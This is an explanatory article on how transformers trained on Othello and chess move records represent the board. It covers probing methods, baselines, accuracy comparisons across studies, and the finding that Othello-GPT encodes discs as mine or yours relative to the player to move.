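# How game-playing transformers represent the board, across model sizes and games

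## Games as move sequences, and the question of an inner board

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, takes a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Since about 2020, researchers have trained small transformers on written records of board games instead of ordinary text, so that the next symbol is the next move or part of it. Such a model is given only lists of moves, with no rules or picture of a board, yet it learns to continue games with very few illegal moves. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained on Othello games in *Emergent World Representations*. They and others have since asked whether such a model works out the board position internally or finds legal moves by some simpler method.

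Games suit this question because a short program can compute the true position after every move, so researchers can check claims about the model's inner board against that position. Here, "board state" means what stands on each square after a given sequence of moves. In chess, it also includes whose turn it is and any remaining rights to castle or capture en passant.

### Othello, chess and checkers as records of moves

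Two players play Othello on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Letters name the columns from left to right, and numbers name the rows from top to bottom. The game starts with black discs on d5 and e4 and white discs on d4 and e5 (Rose, 2005, *Othello*). Black moves first. A move places a new disc on an empty square so that one or more enemy discs lie in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* call this outflanking. The mover must turn over all the discs outflanked by the move, in every direction. A player who cannot outflank any discs loses the turn. Discs stay on the square where they were placed, and the player with more discs at the end wins.

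Rose plays through the opening f5, f6, e6, f4, e3, c5. The disc on e5, which starts out white, shows what makes the game awkward to follow from its record:

| Move | Player | Square played | Discs turned over | Colour of e5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | f5 | e5 | black |
| 2 | White | f6 | e5 | white |
| 3 | Black | e6 | e5 | black |
| 4 | White | f4 | e4, f5 | black |
| 5 | Black | e3 | e4 | black |
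| 6 | White | c5 | d5, e5 | white |

The disc on e5 changes colour four times in six moves, yet "e5" never appears in the list of moves. Nobody plays on the four centre squares, and an Othello transcript lists the moves in order but not the flips. To find the colour of e5, you have to work out which moves outflanked it. That depends on the colours of other discs at the time, which depend on earlier flips. Othello-GPT's vocabulary also has no symbol for a pass, so late in a game you cannot always tell who placed a disc by counting moves.

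Chess is the more complicated game, but its record is in one respect easier to follow. A piece keeps its colour for the whole game, and only a pawn that promotes changes its kind. In UCI notation, a format that chess programs use, g1f3 means that whatever stood on g1 now stands on f3. To learn what occupies f3, one can usually find the last move that ended there and trace that piece back to its starting square without consulting the rest of the board. Castling and en passant are exceptions: castling also moves a rook that the notation leaves out, and en passant removes a pawn from a square that the move does not mention. Most chess books write a knight's move from g1 to f3 as Nf3, which names the piece (N for knight) but omits the square it came from.

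In checkers, too, a piece keeps its colour. The pieces move diagonally and stand only on the dark squares. A capturing piece jumps over enemy pieces and removes them, so a move can empty squares other than the one the piece left. An ordinary piece that reaches the far row gains new moves.

### What a transformer does with a transcript

The model works on tokens, the units into which its designers split the sequence. Othello-GPT has 60 of them, one for each square except the four in the centre. A chess model can use one token per square, so that g1f3 becomes two tokens, or one token per character. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) used a vocabulary of 32 characters, so Nf3 takes three tokens.

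At each point in a game, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts its weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Training does not reward winning, and it rewards legality only indirectly, so the choice of games matters a good deal. In random games, where each move is chosen uniformly from the legal ones, the best possible prediction gives every legal move equal probability, so the model can improve only by matching the rules more closely. In games between people, the best prediction also depends on the players' strategy and habits.

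Inside the model, each token first becomes a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width (512 in Othello-GPT). The layers then change this vector by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token position the residual stream: the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions. A head gives every position up to the current one a weight, takes the weighted average of what it reads there, and adds the result to the current position's vector. Later tokens are out of reach. The second part, the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It expands the vector, usually to four times the width, applies a simple nonlinear function and projects the result back down.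 With x for the vector at one position, a layer computes

x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the latest position into a score for each possible next token. Any information the model uses for its prediction must have reached that vector by then, so the residual stream is the natural place to look for a board. The number of layers also limits how many sequential steps the model can take. An eight-layer model has eight rounds of attention and MLP whether the game so far has five moves or fifty, so it cannot replay a long game at one move per layer.

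Layers and width also fix the size of the model, to a good approximation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count the parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, as follows. Attention needs four matrices of width × width per layer. The MLP block needs two matrices between the width and four times the width, which makes 8 × width². Together:

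parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

Othello-GPT and Karvonen's smaller chess model both have 8 layers of width 512, so the formula gives 12 × 8 × 512², or about 25 million parameters, for each. Karvonen's larger model has 16 layers of the same width, and so about 50 million parameters. A model with 12 layers of width 768 has about 85 million. The formula leaves out the table that turns tokens into vectors. This table adds only about 31,000 parameters to Othello-GPT, but it would add about 39 million to a language model of width 768 with the 50,257 tokens that Kaplan and colleagues used.

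A model's parameter count doubles when the number of layers doubles and quadruples when the width doubles. Karvonen's two models therefore differ in both depth and parameter count, so comparing them does not show which of the two made a difference.

### What counts as a world model

The phrase "world model" has two easily confused meanings. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, a world model represents both the state of the environment and how actions change it. A planner can use it to simulate future moves and compare their outcomes. Work on game transcripts mostly uses a weaker sense: an internal representation from which the current board can be recovered. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, explicitly adopt this sense and distinguish it from a forward simulator.

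Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make the weaker sense precise. Let W be the world (here, a game in progress), α the process that turns it into input (writing down the moves), f₁ the part of the network that turns the input into activations, and φ the function that takes the game to its board. The activations contain a world model if there is a simple function g such that

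φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

In words, reading the board off the activations with g gives the same answer as looking at the board. The function g must be simple because a sufficiently complicated one could compute the board from the moves by itself, and its success would then be little evidence about the network. For the same reason, the definition counts a world model as learned only if no equally simple function can get the board straight from the input. Whether an Othello square is occupied fails this second test. A square outside the centre has a disc on it exactly when its token has already occurred, so even a linear function of the transcript can separate empty squares from full ones, although it cannot in general give the colours of the discs.

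Good play is not enough to meet this definition. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. A network can also meet the definition without simulating future positions.

Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, care about the weaker sense largely because of the stronger one. A system that plans needs some representation of the state it plans from. If small and larger models encode that state in the same way, they meet one precondition for also sharing planning circuits, the parts of a network that carry out the planning. Researchers could then hope to study those circuits first in small models, where they are easiest to take apart. Elhage and colleagues start with very small transformers for a similar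 reason. They want to find simple patterns that still apply in large ones, and perhaps to anticipate the safety problems of models that nobody has built yet. However, a shared encoding does not establish that the models plan, since a model may encode the board perfectly and still pick its move without look-ahead, that is, without using representations of later moves or positions.

### Two explanations of legal play

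Othello-GPT almost always plays legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases after training on 20 million random games and in 5.17% after training on a much smaller set of championship games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. One explanation is that the model tracks the board and has learned which moves the rules allow on it. The other is that it has learned what Li and colleagues call "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between moves, with no model of the game that produced them.

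The model has not memorised whole games, so the crudest version of the second explanation is wrong. Li and colleagues trained another copy on random games that excluded one of Black's four possible first moves, and with it a quarter of the game tree. On games that began with the missing move, the error rate was still only 0.02%. Karvonen sampled 100 of the chess models' games and found that, by the tenth turn, none still matched a game in the training data.

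These tests do not rule out subtler versions, because a correlation can also hold in games the model was not trained on. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that neural networks tend to learn shortcuts for as long as shortcuts keep improving their predictions. Mitchell (2025), in *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM*, accepts that there is some evidence of world models in transformers trained on narrow domains such as Othello and chess, but also sees evidence for large "bags of heuristics". In Othello, one heuristic might link a few recent moves near c5 to the chance that c5 is now legal. Enough of these heuristics could produce a very high legal-move rate (the share of predicted moves that the rules allow) without the network representing the complete board, so the rate alone cannot show whether it does.

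A more direct test is to query the model about where the pieces are. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) did this with prompts alone in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. They trained a 12-layer model of width 768 on human chess games in UCI notation, with one token per square. A move in this notation begins with the square a piece leaves, so they could give the model the start of a game plus one more square and read its next prediction as the destination of the piece on that square. For example, the prompt could be the opening e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 followed by f1, where White has a bishop. Predicting b5 would be legal, but predicting g1 would suggest that the model has lost track of which piece is on f1, since bishops can't move sideways.

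Such answers mix knowledge of the position with knowledge of the rules and of good play. To ask about location alone, Toshniwal and colleagues trained further models on games in which a random share of the moves (15% with the largest training set) carried a letter for the type of piece. After the same opening they could then prompt with N, and a model that had kept track of White's knights should answer f3 or b1. They ran each test on 1,000 positions from well into unseen games, leaving out pawns:

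| Correct answers (%) | 15,000 training games | 50,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the type of piece that moved next (models trained with some piece letters) | 91.3 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
| Legal destination for the piece that moved next (plain notation) | 74.0 | 92.9 | 97.7 |
| Legal destination for another movable piece (plain notation) | 65.5 | 85.8 | 91.9 |

Training on more games also changed the kinds of errors the model made. In 1,000 test positions, the plain-notation model trained on 15,000 games sent the piece that moved next to a square its type can never reach 168 times. With 200,000 games, it did so once. Most of the remaining errors were moves through an occupied square (10) or moves that left the player's own king in check (12), both of which involve several squares at once. Limiting attention to the latest 50 tokens lowered the score for the piece that moved next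 from 97.7% to 95.8% with the largest training set, and from 92.9% to 86.0% with the middle one, so the model does use earlier parts of the game.

Adding training games helped far more than adding parameters. Toshniwal and colleagues also trained 16-layer models of width 768 and 24-layer models of width 1,024, which have roughly 113 and 302 million parameters by the formula above. With 200,000 games, all three sizes scored between 97.5% and 98.2% on the same measure. With 15,000 games, the largest model scored lowest, at 67.8%.

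These results are strong evidence that the model tracks the board, but Toshniwal and colleagues tested only its answers, not its activations. A correct answer about one knight leaves open whether the model also represented the rest of the board at that moment. It might trace the knight back through the transcript only when prompted for its location. The location test is also limited to models that received some piece letters in training, which give a hint about the board that plain notation does not. Li and colleagues went beyond the model's answers and trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the board from the activations of Othello-GPT.

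## What a board probe measures

To make a probe, researchers run a trained model over some games and save the residual stream after a chosen layer at each move. They pair each saved vector with the true board, computed by a program that implements the game's rules. The probe learns to predict the board from most of these pairs while the model's weights stay fixed. Its per-square accuracy is the share of squares it classifies correctly in the remaining pairs. A high score shows that the vector contains the board in a form this kind of probe can read. But it is weak evidence about the model if the probe could have computed the board itself or if simple guessing would have scored nearly as well.

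### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe multiplies the vector by one matrix. For a single square, with x for the vector,

p = softmax(Wx)

In Othello-GPT, x has 512 numbers and W has three rows, one for each possible state of the square. Each row is a direction in the space of activations, and multiplying W by x scores how far x points in each direction. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and training adjusts W to make the true state more probable. W has 1,536 adjustable numbers per square, or about 98,000 for the whole board. Chess probes choose between 13 states (six kinds of piece in two colours, plus empty), so they need 6,656 numbers per square if x is the same size.

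Li and colleagues also trained a nonlinear probe with two layers:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

Here W₂ computes a set of hidden values, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ turns the result into scores. The hidden layer lets the probe combine facts in ways that no single direction can express. Suppose a model has one direction for "this disc belongs to the player to move" and another for "it is Black's turn". The probe can use both to compute whether the disc is black, which it is if both statements are true or both are false.

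The amount of training data varies considerably between studies. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained one linear probe per layer of Othello-GPT and tested it on 1,000 held-out games. The probes converged after about 100,000 samples. Karvonen used 10,000 chess games for training and another 10,000 for testing, with one set of 64 probes for White's moves and another for Black's. Li and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of their vector-square pairs to the training set. Because they split the data by pair rather than by game, positions from one game can appear in both the training and test sets, which may inflate the test score of a probe that can memorise.

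### When the probe does the work

A large enough probe could replay the game from any activations that still contain the moves, which is why the definition of a world model requires a simple function. Nanda and colleagues warn that an expressive enough probe may compute or memorise a feature rather than extract it. In practice, accuracy rose when Li and colleagues gave their nonlinear probes more hidden units.

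A linear probe is much safer in this respect because it cannot compute a chain of flips. But it will score badly if a model stores the board in some form other than directions, even though the next layer may easily use that information. A low linear score is therefore poor evidence that a model does not represent the board.

Researchers compare a probe's score with baselines to find out how much of it is due to the model. The results below are for probes that classify Othello squares as black, white or empty. The ranges cover the eight layers, and the trained network is the one that learned from random games.

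| Source of the answer | Squares correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Always answering "empty" | about 47 |
| Most common content of that square at that move | 61.8 |
| Linear probe, untrained network | 71.1–73.3 |
| Nonlinear probe, untrained network | 73.6–74.6 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 76.9–79.6 |
| Nonlinear probe, trained network | 88.7–98.3 |

The second row comes from Nanda and colleagues, who counted contents in 60,000 games, and the probe results come from Li and colleagues.

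The first baseline, always answering "empty", controls for how common empty squares are. After t moves, 60 − t of the 64 squares are empty. Over the first 59 moves, that is an average of 30 squares, or 47%, so this baseline is wrong about 53% of the time. Li and colleagues report its error rate as 52.95%, but a footnote in the same paper gives its accuracy, 47%, as its error rate. Guessing the most common content of each square at each move also accounts for regularities of the game, such as how early a given square tends to fill up.

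The untrained network has the same architecture with random weights. Its activations still contain the moves in scrambled form, so a probe can recover part of the board, mostly which squares someone has played on. This baseline is the most useful check on capable probes. Adding a hidden layer to the probe improves its score by only one to three percentage points on the untrained network, compared with up to 20 on the trained one, so the nonlinear probe evidently can't compute the board from just any vector that contains the moves.

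Nanda and colleagues report only 34–37% accuracy for a linear probe on an untrained network. A probe that always answered "empty" would score higher, so their version of this control is a poor baseline.

In chess, Karvonen's probes were about 75% accurate on untrained networks, compared with 99.1% and 99.6% on the trained networks with 8 and 16 layers. Karvonen also gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the probe's "knight" answers that are right with the share of actual knights it finds. On the untrained networks, the probes were much worse at identifying pieces than empty squares, with F1 scores of 0.47 to 0.68 for the various pieces and about 0.82 for empty squares. On the trained networks, F1 was at least 0.97 for empty squares and every piece.

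A probe could do better on a trained network than on an untrained one even if the trained network had not computed the board. In Othello, training might teach a model to keep an orderly record of who played where, without ever working out which discs flip. A probe would read far more from that record than from the scrambled one in an untrained network.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, deals with this gap by giving the tidy list to a predictor directly, with no game-playing model involved. The accuracy that simple inputs of this kind already allow is the floor. The ceiling is the best accuracy that the full input allows, and the headroom is the distance between them. A probe's result then becomes the share of the headroom that it recovers:

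U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For numerical targets, Garg defines the floor and ceiling in terms of R², the share of variance explained. If T is the target and O is the simple inputs, the floor is 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T). The ceiling uses the same formula with the full input in place of O. For the contents of squares, Garg uses accuracy instead of R².

The correction can matter a lot. Earlier researchers probed two sizes of the language model Llama-2 for the coordinates of places in New York City and found R² values of 0.22 and 0.36. Garg got 0.33 from the spelling of the place names alone.

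A target can have no headroom either because it hardly depends on anything the model has to infer or because the input contains too little information to infer it. Only the first can happen in Othello, where the moves determine the board completely and the ceiling is exactly 1. Passes don't make the board ambiguous, because a player passes only when there is no legal move. Whether a square is occupied has no headroom, because it can be read directly from the transcript. Probing for the colours of the discs can show that a model has computed something.

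Garg tested the released Othello-GPT model on 1,000 random games, taking eight positions from each and all 64 squares of each position. That makes 512,000 cases. Garg split them by game: 60% to fit the probes, 20% to choose the layer and the type of probe, and 20% for the final test. There were three floors, each adding information to the one before:

- **Position:** the number of the move and the location of the square.
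- **Recency:** also whether the square was among the last four moves and who played it, and how far it is from the latest move.
- **Placement:** also whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how many moves ago.

The placement floor amounts to the board as it would look if no disc were ever flipped. In the opening f5, f6, e6, f4, for example, Black places a disc on f5 with the first move and White flips it with the fourth. The placement inputs record only that Black played on f5, so a predictor using them will tend to label the disc black when it is white.

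The probes used two ways of labelling the squares: the absolute encoding (black, white or empty) and the relative encoding (mine, yours or empty, from the view of the player to move).

| | Position | Recency | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor accuracy, absolute encoding | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Floor accuracy, relative encoding | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Headroom recovered: linear probe, absolute (accuracy 0.745) | 33% | 24% | −30% |
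| Headroom recovered: nonlinear probe, absolute (0.892) | 72% | 68% | 45% |
| Headroom recovered: linear probe, relative (0.986) | 96% | 96% | 92% |

The position floor of 0.62 agrees with the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues found by counting the most common contents. The two figures should agree because they are based on the same information.

The placement column most changes how the older results should be read. At 0.745, the linear probe for black and white beats every simple guess and the untrained networks, but falls short of the 0.80 reached by a nonlinear predictor that uses who placed each disc and ignores flips. The probe's score is therefore no evidence that the model tracks flips. Comparing a linear probe with a nonlinear predictor is slightly unfair, but Garg still found a floor of 0.762 with linear predictors only. The percentage is negative because this probe cannot read the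 disc colours, which the network stores relative to the player to move. A probe for that relative encoding, with exactly the same capacity, reaches 0.986.

Garg also gave linear probes the placement inputs and the activations together. The activations added 18.0 percentage points over placement alone in the relative encoding and nothing (−0.1 points) in the absolute encoding. This is the cleanest evidence of the set because the probe already has the list of moves, so the activations can only help with the flips, which the list lacks.

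The 45% for the nonlinear probe deserves less weight because Garg trained it on about 4,700 positions per square and treats the resulting accuracies as lower bounds. Nanda and colleagues report 98.7% accuracy for the same kind of probe. At that accuracy, the probe would recover about 93% of the headroom above placement.

The choice of floor also affects how much is left for the probes to recover. A predictor that guessed flips by rules of thumb, for example that a disc in the middle of the board has probably changed colour, would score higher than placement and leave less. So the 92% rules out placement as an explanation of the linear probe's success, but the network could still be working out flips either exactly or by many good approximations.

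### From squares to boards

Per-square accuracy sounds better than it is. Karvonen's 16-layer chess model gives 99.6%, which leaves 0.4% of 64 squares, or about 0.26 wrong squares per board. If errors fell on squares independently, the whole-board accuracy (the share of positions with every square right) would be

0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.77

For the 8-layer model, a per-square accuracy of 99.1% means an average of 0.58 wrong squares per board. If errors were independent, the probe would get all 64 squares right on about 56% of boards (0.991⁶⁴ ≈ 0.56). A difference of half a percentage point in per-square accuracy thus becomes a difference of 21 percentage points in the share of boards that are entirely correct.

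If errors on different squares aren't independent, an average of 0.26 wrong squares per board could mean that anywhere from 74% to 99.6% of boards are fully right. The low figure applies if no board has more than one error, and the high figure if the errors all fall on a few boards that are wrong on every square. The true share should be above the 77% that independence implies, because errors tend to occur together. In chess, misplacing one piece usually makes two squares wrong, the one where the piece stands and the one where the probe puts it. In Othello, a single move can flip a whole line of discs, so one missed capture can produce several errors.

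Some positions are also harder than others. Suppose nine positions in ten have a per-square accuracy of 99.9% and the tenth has 96.9%. The average is still 99.6%, but even with independent errors within each position, 86% of boards would be fully right, compared with 77% if every position had the average accuracy. In Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues found that probe accuracy drops towards the end of the game. Li and colleagues found that accuracy also varies by square, with nonlinear probes of moderate size doing best on squares whose contents had stayed the same for some time but not too long.

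Most probe studies report results only for single squares, so whole-board figures are scarce. Nanda and colleagues checked whether their probes got all 64 squares right at any layer of Othello-GPT, and the share of positions where no layer's probes did grew as the game went on. This test demands more than legal play does, because a move's legality depends only on the squares in line with it, and a model can play legally with an error elsewhere on the board.

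The best measurements of how errors cluster come from models trained to output the board directly. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained transformers and several recurrent networks on 10 million human chess games to predict the full position after every move. Each position has 75 labels, which cover the 64 squares, the side to move, castling and en passant rights, and the move counters. The middle column below shows the share of positions their transformers would get entirely right if errors were independent, calculated as the label accuracy to the power of 75.

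| Transformer and test games | Single labels correct (%) | Whole positions if errors were independent (%) | Whole positions measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million parameters, human games | 95.83 | 4 | 26.7 |
| 8 million, human games | 99.45 | 66 | 74.4 |
| 8 million, random games | 92.48 | 0.3 | 8.6 |
| 18 million, random games | 99.05 | 49 | 59.5 |
| 37 million, random games | 99.33 | 60 | 72.9 |

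In every row, the measured figure is well above the one that assumes independent errors, and the gap is largest where errors are common. The table can't replace the missing whole-board scores for probes, because these transformers learned from the board itself and part of the clustering may come from the counters. But it does suggest that 0.996⁶⁴ is a conservative estimate for Karvonen's model. Tracking a whole game is even harder. The transformer with 8 million parameters got every position right in only 11.9% of human games, and the one with 37 million did so in 4.9% of random games.

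### Why scores from different studies do not rank models

Nanda and colleagues' best linear probe on Othello-GPT and Karvonen's best on chess both score 99.6%, but the equal scores don't show that the two models represent their boards equally well. The Othello probe classifies each square into one of three states, while the chess probe has 13 to choose from. The number of empty squares, which are usually the easiest to classify, also changes differently during a game. A chess board starts half empty and captures empty more squares, while an Othello board starts with 60 of its 64 squares empty and fills up.

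In chess, squares whose pieces have not moved yet are also easy. Early in a game, a probe can place most pieces correctly just from how far the game has gone. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) therefore leaves out pieces on their starting squares. Ignoring these and the empty squares lowered the F1 score of a linear chess probe only from 0.99 to 0.98, so easy squares do not explain that probe's success. The same scoring gave 0.01 for features taken from the model's first layer, where linear probes find very little of the board. Because a nearly uninformative layer scores close to zero, this scale is easier to interpret than one on which untrained networks get 75%.

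What a probe measures also depends on how moves are split into tokens. Every Othello token is a complete move, but a chess model that reads single characters reads some tokens at which the board position is unclear. After the "f" of "Nf3", for example, the knight's destination is still incomplete. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) uses a chess notation with one token per square and probes only the tokens that complete a move. It also probes only the last layer, whereas Karvonen reports the best result across all layers.

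Accuracy can depend more on the test games than on the model. At roughly 17 to 21 million parameters, the four architectures in Walker and Lyons all got between 99.85% and 99.94% of whole positions right on human games. On random games cut to the same lengths, they got between 92.5% and 98.1%. On full-length random games, which are nearly five times as long as the human ones, the transformer got only 59.5%.

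Probe scores can differ quite a bit even for the same model. Using a nonlinear probe on Othello-GPT with the absolute encoding, Garg reports 89.2% and Nanda and colleagues report 98.7%, most likely because Garg trained the probe on a small number of positions.

A comparison of probe results is fair when the game, notation, encoding, test games and probe training all match, as they do for Karvonen's two chess models. Error rates are then more informative than accuracies, because a rise in accuracy from 99.1% to 99.6% cuts the number of wrong squares by more than half.

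### What a probe score leaves open

Even a high, well-controlled probe score cannot show that the model uses the board. The probe is a separate classifier, and the model never receives its output. Information can also sit in the residual stream as a by-product of another computation, or where no later step reads it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) shows that a linear probe can recover the board even from an Othello model with a single layer. Only the final matrix comes after that layer, and it can only add up directions. Deciding whether a move is legal requires combining several squares, so a board that first appears after the layer comes too late to be the basis of the decision.

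In most of their 24 chess models, each with 86 million parameters, Balogh and Jelasity found that the board their probes decoded had no causal role in predicting the next token. They probed the last layer, so the models may still have used a board in earlier ones. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) argue more broadly in *From States to Dynamics* that a model can make almost only legal moves, and a probe can decode its board almost perfectly, while the model probably relies on memorised statistics of familiar sequences. To find out whether a model uses its board, researchers have to change the encoded position during a forward pass and see whether the predicted moves change with it.

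## Black and white, or mine and yours: the encoding in Othello

To edit the board inside a model, researchers need to know how the model encodes it. They first reported that Othello-GPT's encoding was nonlinear. Five months later, labelling the discs differently allowed a linear probe to read almost the whole board from the same model.

### The case for a nonlinear board

Li and colleagues used linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty in an Othello-GPT model trained on random games. These probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. The error of nonlinear probes fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh. The gap was smaller on a second model, trained on championship games, where the best linear probe had an error of 23.6% and the best nonlinear one 9.4%. Li and colleagues concluded that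 the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

This mattered beyond Othello because much of the research on how neural networks work internally relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store features as directions in the space of activations. One practical reason to expect this is that attention heads and MLP blocks start by multiplying what they read from the residual stream by a matrix, which can pick out any set of directions in one step. Directions also make a network easier to study, because the residual stream is a sum and researchers can work out how much each head or MLP block contributed to a given direction. If Othello-GPT kept its board in some other form and still used it, researchers would need different tools.

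### From one neuron to new labels

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), Nanda describes finding the linear encoding in about 20 hours of work. He started with two games that differed only in the 30th move. The change made one square illegal for the next player, and the model's score for that square dropped. He then copied the activations of single neurons from the first game into the second to see which would bring the score back up. Copying one neuron in the sixth layer reversed 75% of the drop.

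To find out what this neuron responds to, he looked at the 30 moves, out of about 3,000, at which it was most active. The pattern involved three squares in a diagonal line. The near square was empty, and a disc played there would outflank the one in the middle. With Black to move, the middle disc was white and the far one black; with White to move, the colours were reversed. These two colour patterns are the same pattern (empty, yours, mine) from the view of the player to move.

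Nanda wrote in his notes, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". He trained one linear probe on positions with Black to move and another on positions with White to move, leaving out the first and last five moves of each game. Both were almost perfectly accurate. The "black rather than white" direction in one probe was nearly opposite to the one in the other. Each probe also worked fairly well on the other player's positions if he swapped black and white in its output. A single probe for all positions uses one direction for black, but the correct direction reverses with every move.

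Nanda and colleagues then trained a single linear probe per layer on all moves, labelling each square mine, yours or empty. They used the same model that Li and colleagues had released.

| Squares correct (%) | Linear probe, black/white/empty | Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | Linear probe, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 62.2 | 63.4 | – |
| After layer 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 90.9 |
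| After layer 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 94.8 |
| After layer 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| After layer 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 98.3 |
| After layer 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| After layer 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.4 |
| After layer 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
| After layer 8 | – | – | 99.5 |

The alignment of the last column is an inference. Nanda and colleagues print all three sets of results under the same eight headings, x⁰ to x⁷, which would put the 90.9% before the first layer. The vector there contains only the latest move and its place in the sequence, which is too little information to get 90.9% of the board right. Moving the column down by one layer also makes it agree with the results of Cao and colleagues, whose linear probes for the relative encoding score 99.4%, 99.5% and 99.4% after the last three layers.

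With this alignment, the linear probe for the relative encoding beats even the nonlinear probe for black and white at every layer where both have a score. The new labels are no easier to guess, since the placement floor that Garg computed is almost the same for both encodings. The probe is also no larger than the one that gets 75%, so the difference must come from how the network arranges the information.

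The relative encoding also appears in models other than the released one. Chawla and colleagues trained models on variants of Othello with altered rules and could again use linear probes to read whether each square was mine, yours or empty, though less accurately in the earlier layers.

Nanda and colleagues label black discs "mine" on odd moves and white discs "mine" on even moves. This works until a player has to pass, after which "mine" and "yours" are swapped. Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by replaying each game to find out whose turn it is.

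### Why black and white defeat a linear probe

Suppose the network stores two facts as directions. For a given disc, let r be +1 if it belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The colour of the disc is then the product of the two:

| Disc belongs to | Player to move | r | p | r × p | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| player to move | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 | black |
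| player to move | White | +1 | −1 | −1 | white |
| opponent | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 | white |
| opponent | White | −1 | −1 | +1 | black |

A linear probe can only compute a score of the form ar + bp + c, with fixed numbers a, b and c. Say it answers "black" when the score is positive and "white" when it is negative. To get both black rows right, it needs

a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0

Adding these gives 2c > 0, so c must be positive. To get both white rows right, it needs

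a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0

Adding these gives 2c < 0, so c must be negative. No choice of a, b and c satisfies both conditions. This is the XOR problem, a standard example of a function that a linear classifier cannot learn.

A linear rule can still get three of the four rows right, for example by predicting "black" only when r and p are both +1. Training doesn't lead to this rule, because the training loss falls as the probe gives the true colour a higher probability, and is large for confident mistakes. If the four cases are equally common, a linear probe minimises this loss by ignoring r and p and giving black and white a probability of one half each.

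A hidden layer solves the problem with just two units:

ReLU(r + p) + ReLU(−r − p)

This equals 2 when r and p have the same sign (the disc is black) and 0 when their signs differ (the disc is white). Nanda suggests that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes learned something like this. If so, the probes computed the disc's color from two facts that the network stores as directions.

The derivation also predicts roughly how well the linear probe for black and white should score. On average, 47% of squares are empty and 53% hold a disc. Emptiness is easy to read: a linear probe can tell empty squares from full ones with 98.9% accuracy as soon as the attention heads of the first layer have run, according to Nanda and colleagues. If a probe recognised every empty square and tossed a coin for the colour of every disc, its accuracy would be

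0.47 + 0.53 / 2 = 0.735

The observed figure is about 75%. The small surplus probably comes from the fact that the two players don't have equally many discs at any given moment. The player who has just moved has added a disc and turned over at least one more, so that player is usually ahead. Cao and colleagues sampled 1,000 positions from the first half or so of the game, each just before a move that flips a single disc. In these, the player to move had about 12 discs and the opponent about 14. A probe that reads only whose turn it is could give every disc to the opponent and be right about 54% of the time. If that share holds in general, the expected accuracy becomes

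0.47 + 0.53 × 0.54 ≈ 0.756

A probe can reach 75% accuracy without any information about the colour of a particular disc. Li and colleagues' linear probes scored a few points higher on the same model. The reason is unclear, but they may have picked up other regularities, such as which player tends to hold a given square at a given stage of the game.

The relative encoding lets a network use the same rules for both players, because the legal moves stay the same if you swap the colour of every disc and whose turn it is. A network that encoded discs as black and white would need two versions of every rule about outflanking, one for each player. The neuron that Nanda found is an example of a single rule that works for both.

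### What this says about features as directions

The result is decent evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, mainly because the hypothesis could have failed here and people disagreed beforehand about whether it would. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, expected the representation to be truly nonlinear. Nanda leaned towards the linear view, but he took the success of Li and colleagues' edits to the model's board representation as moderate evidence against it.

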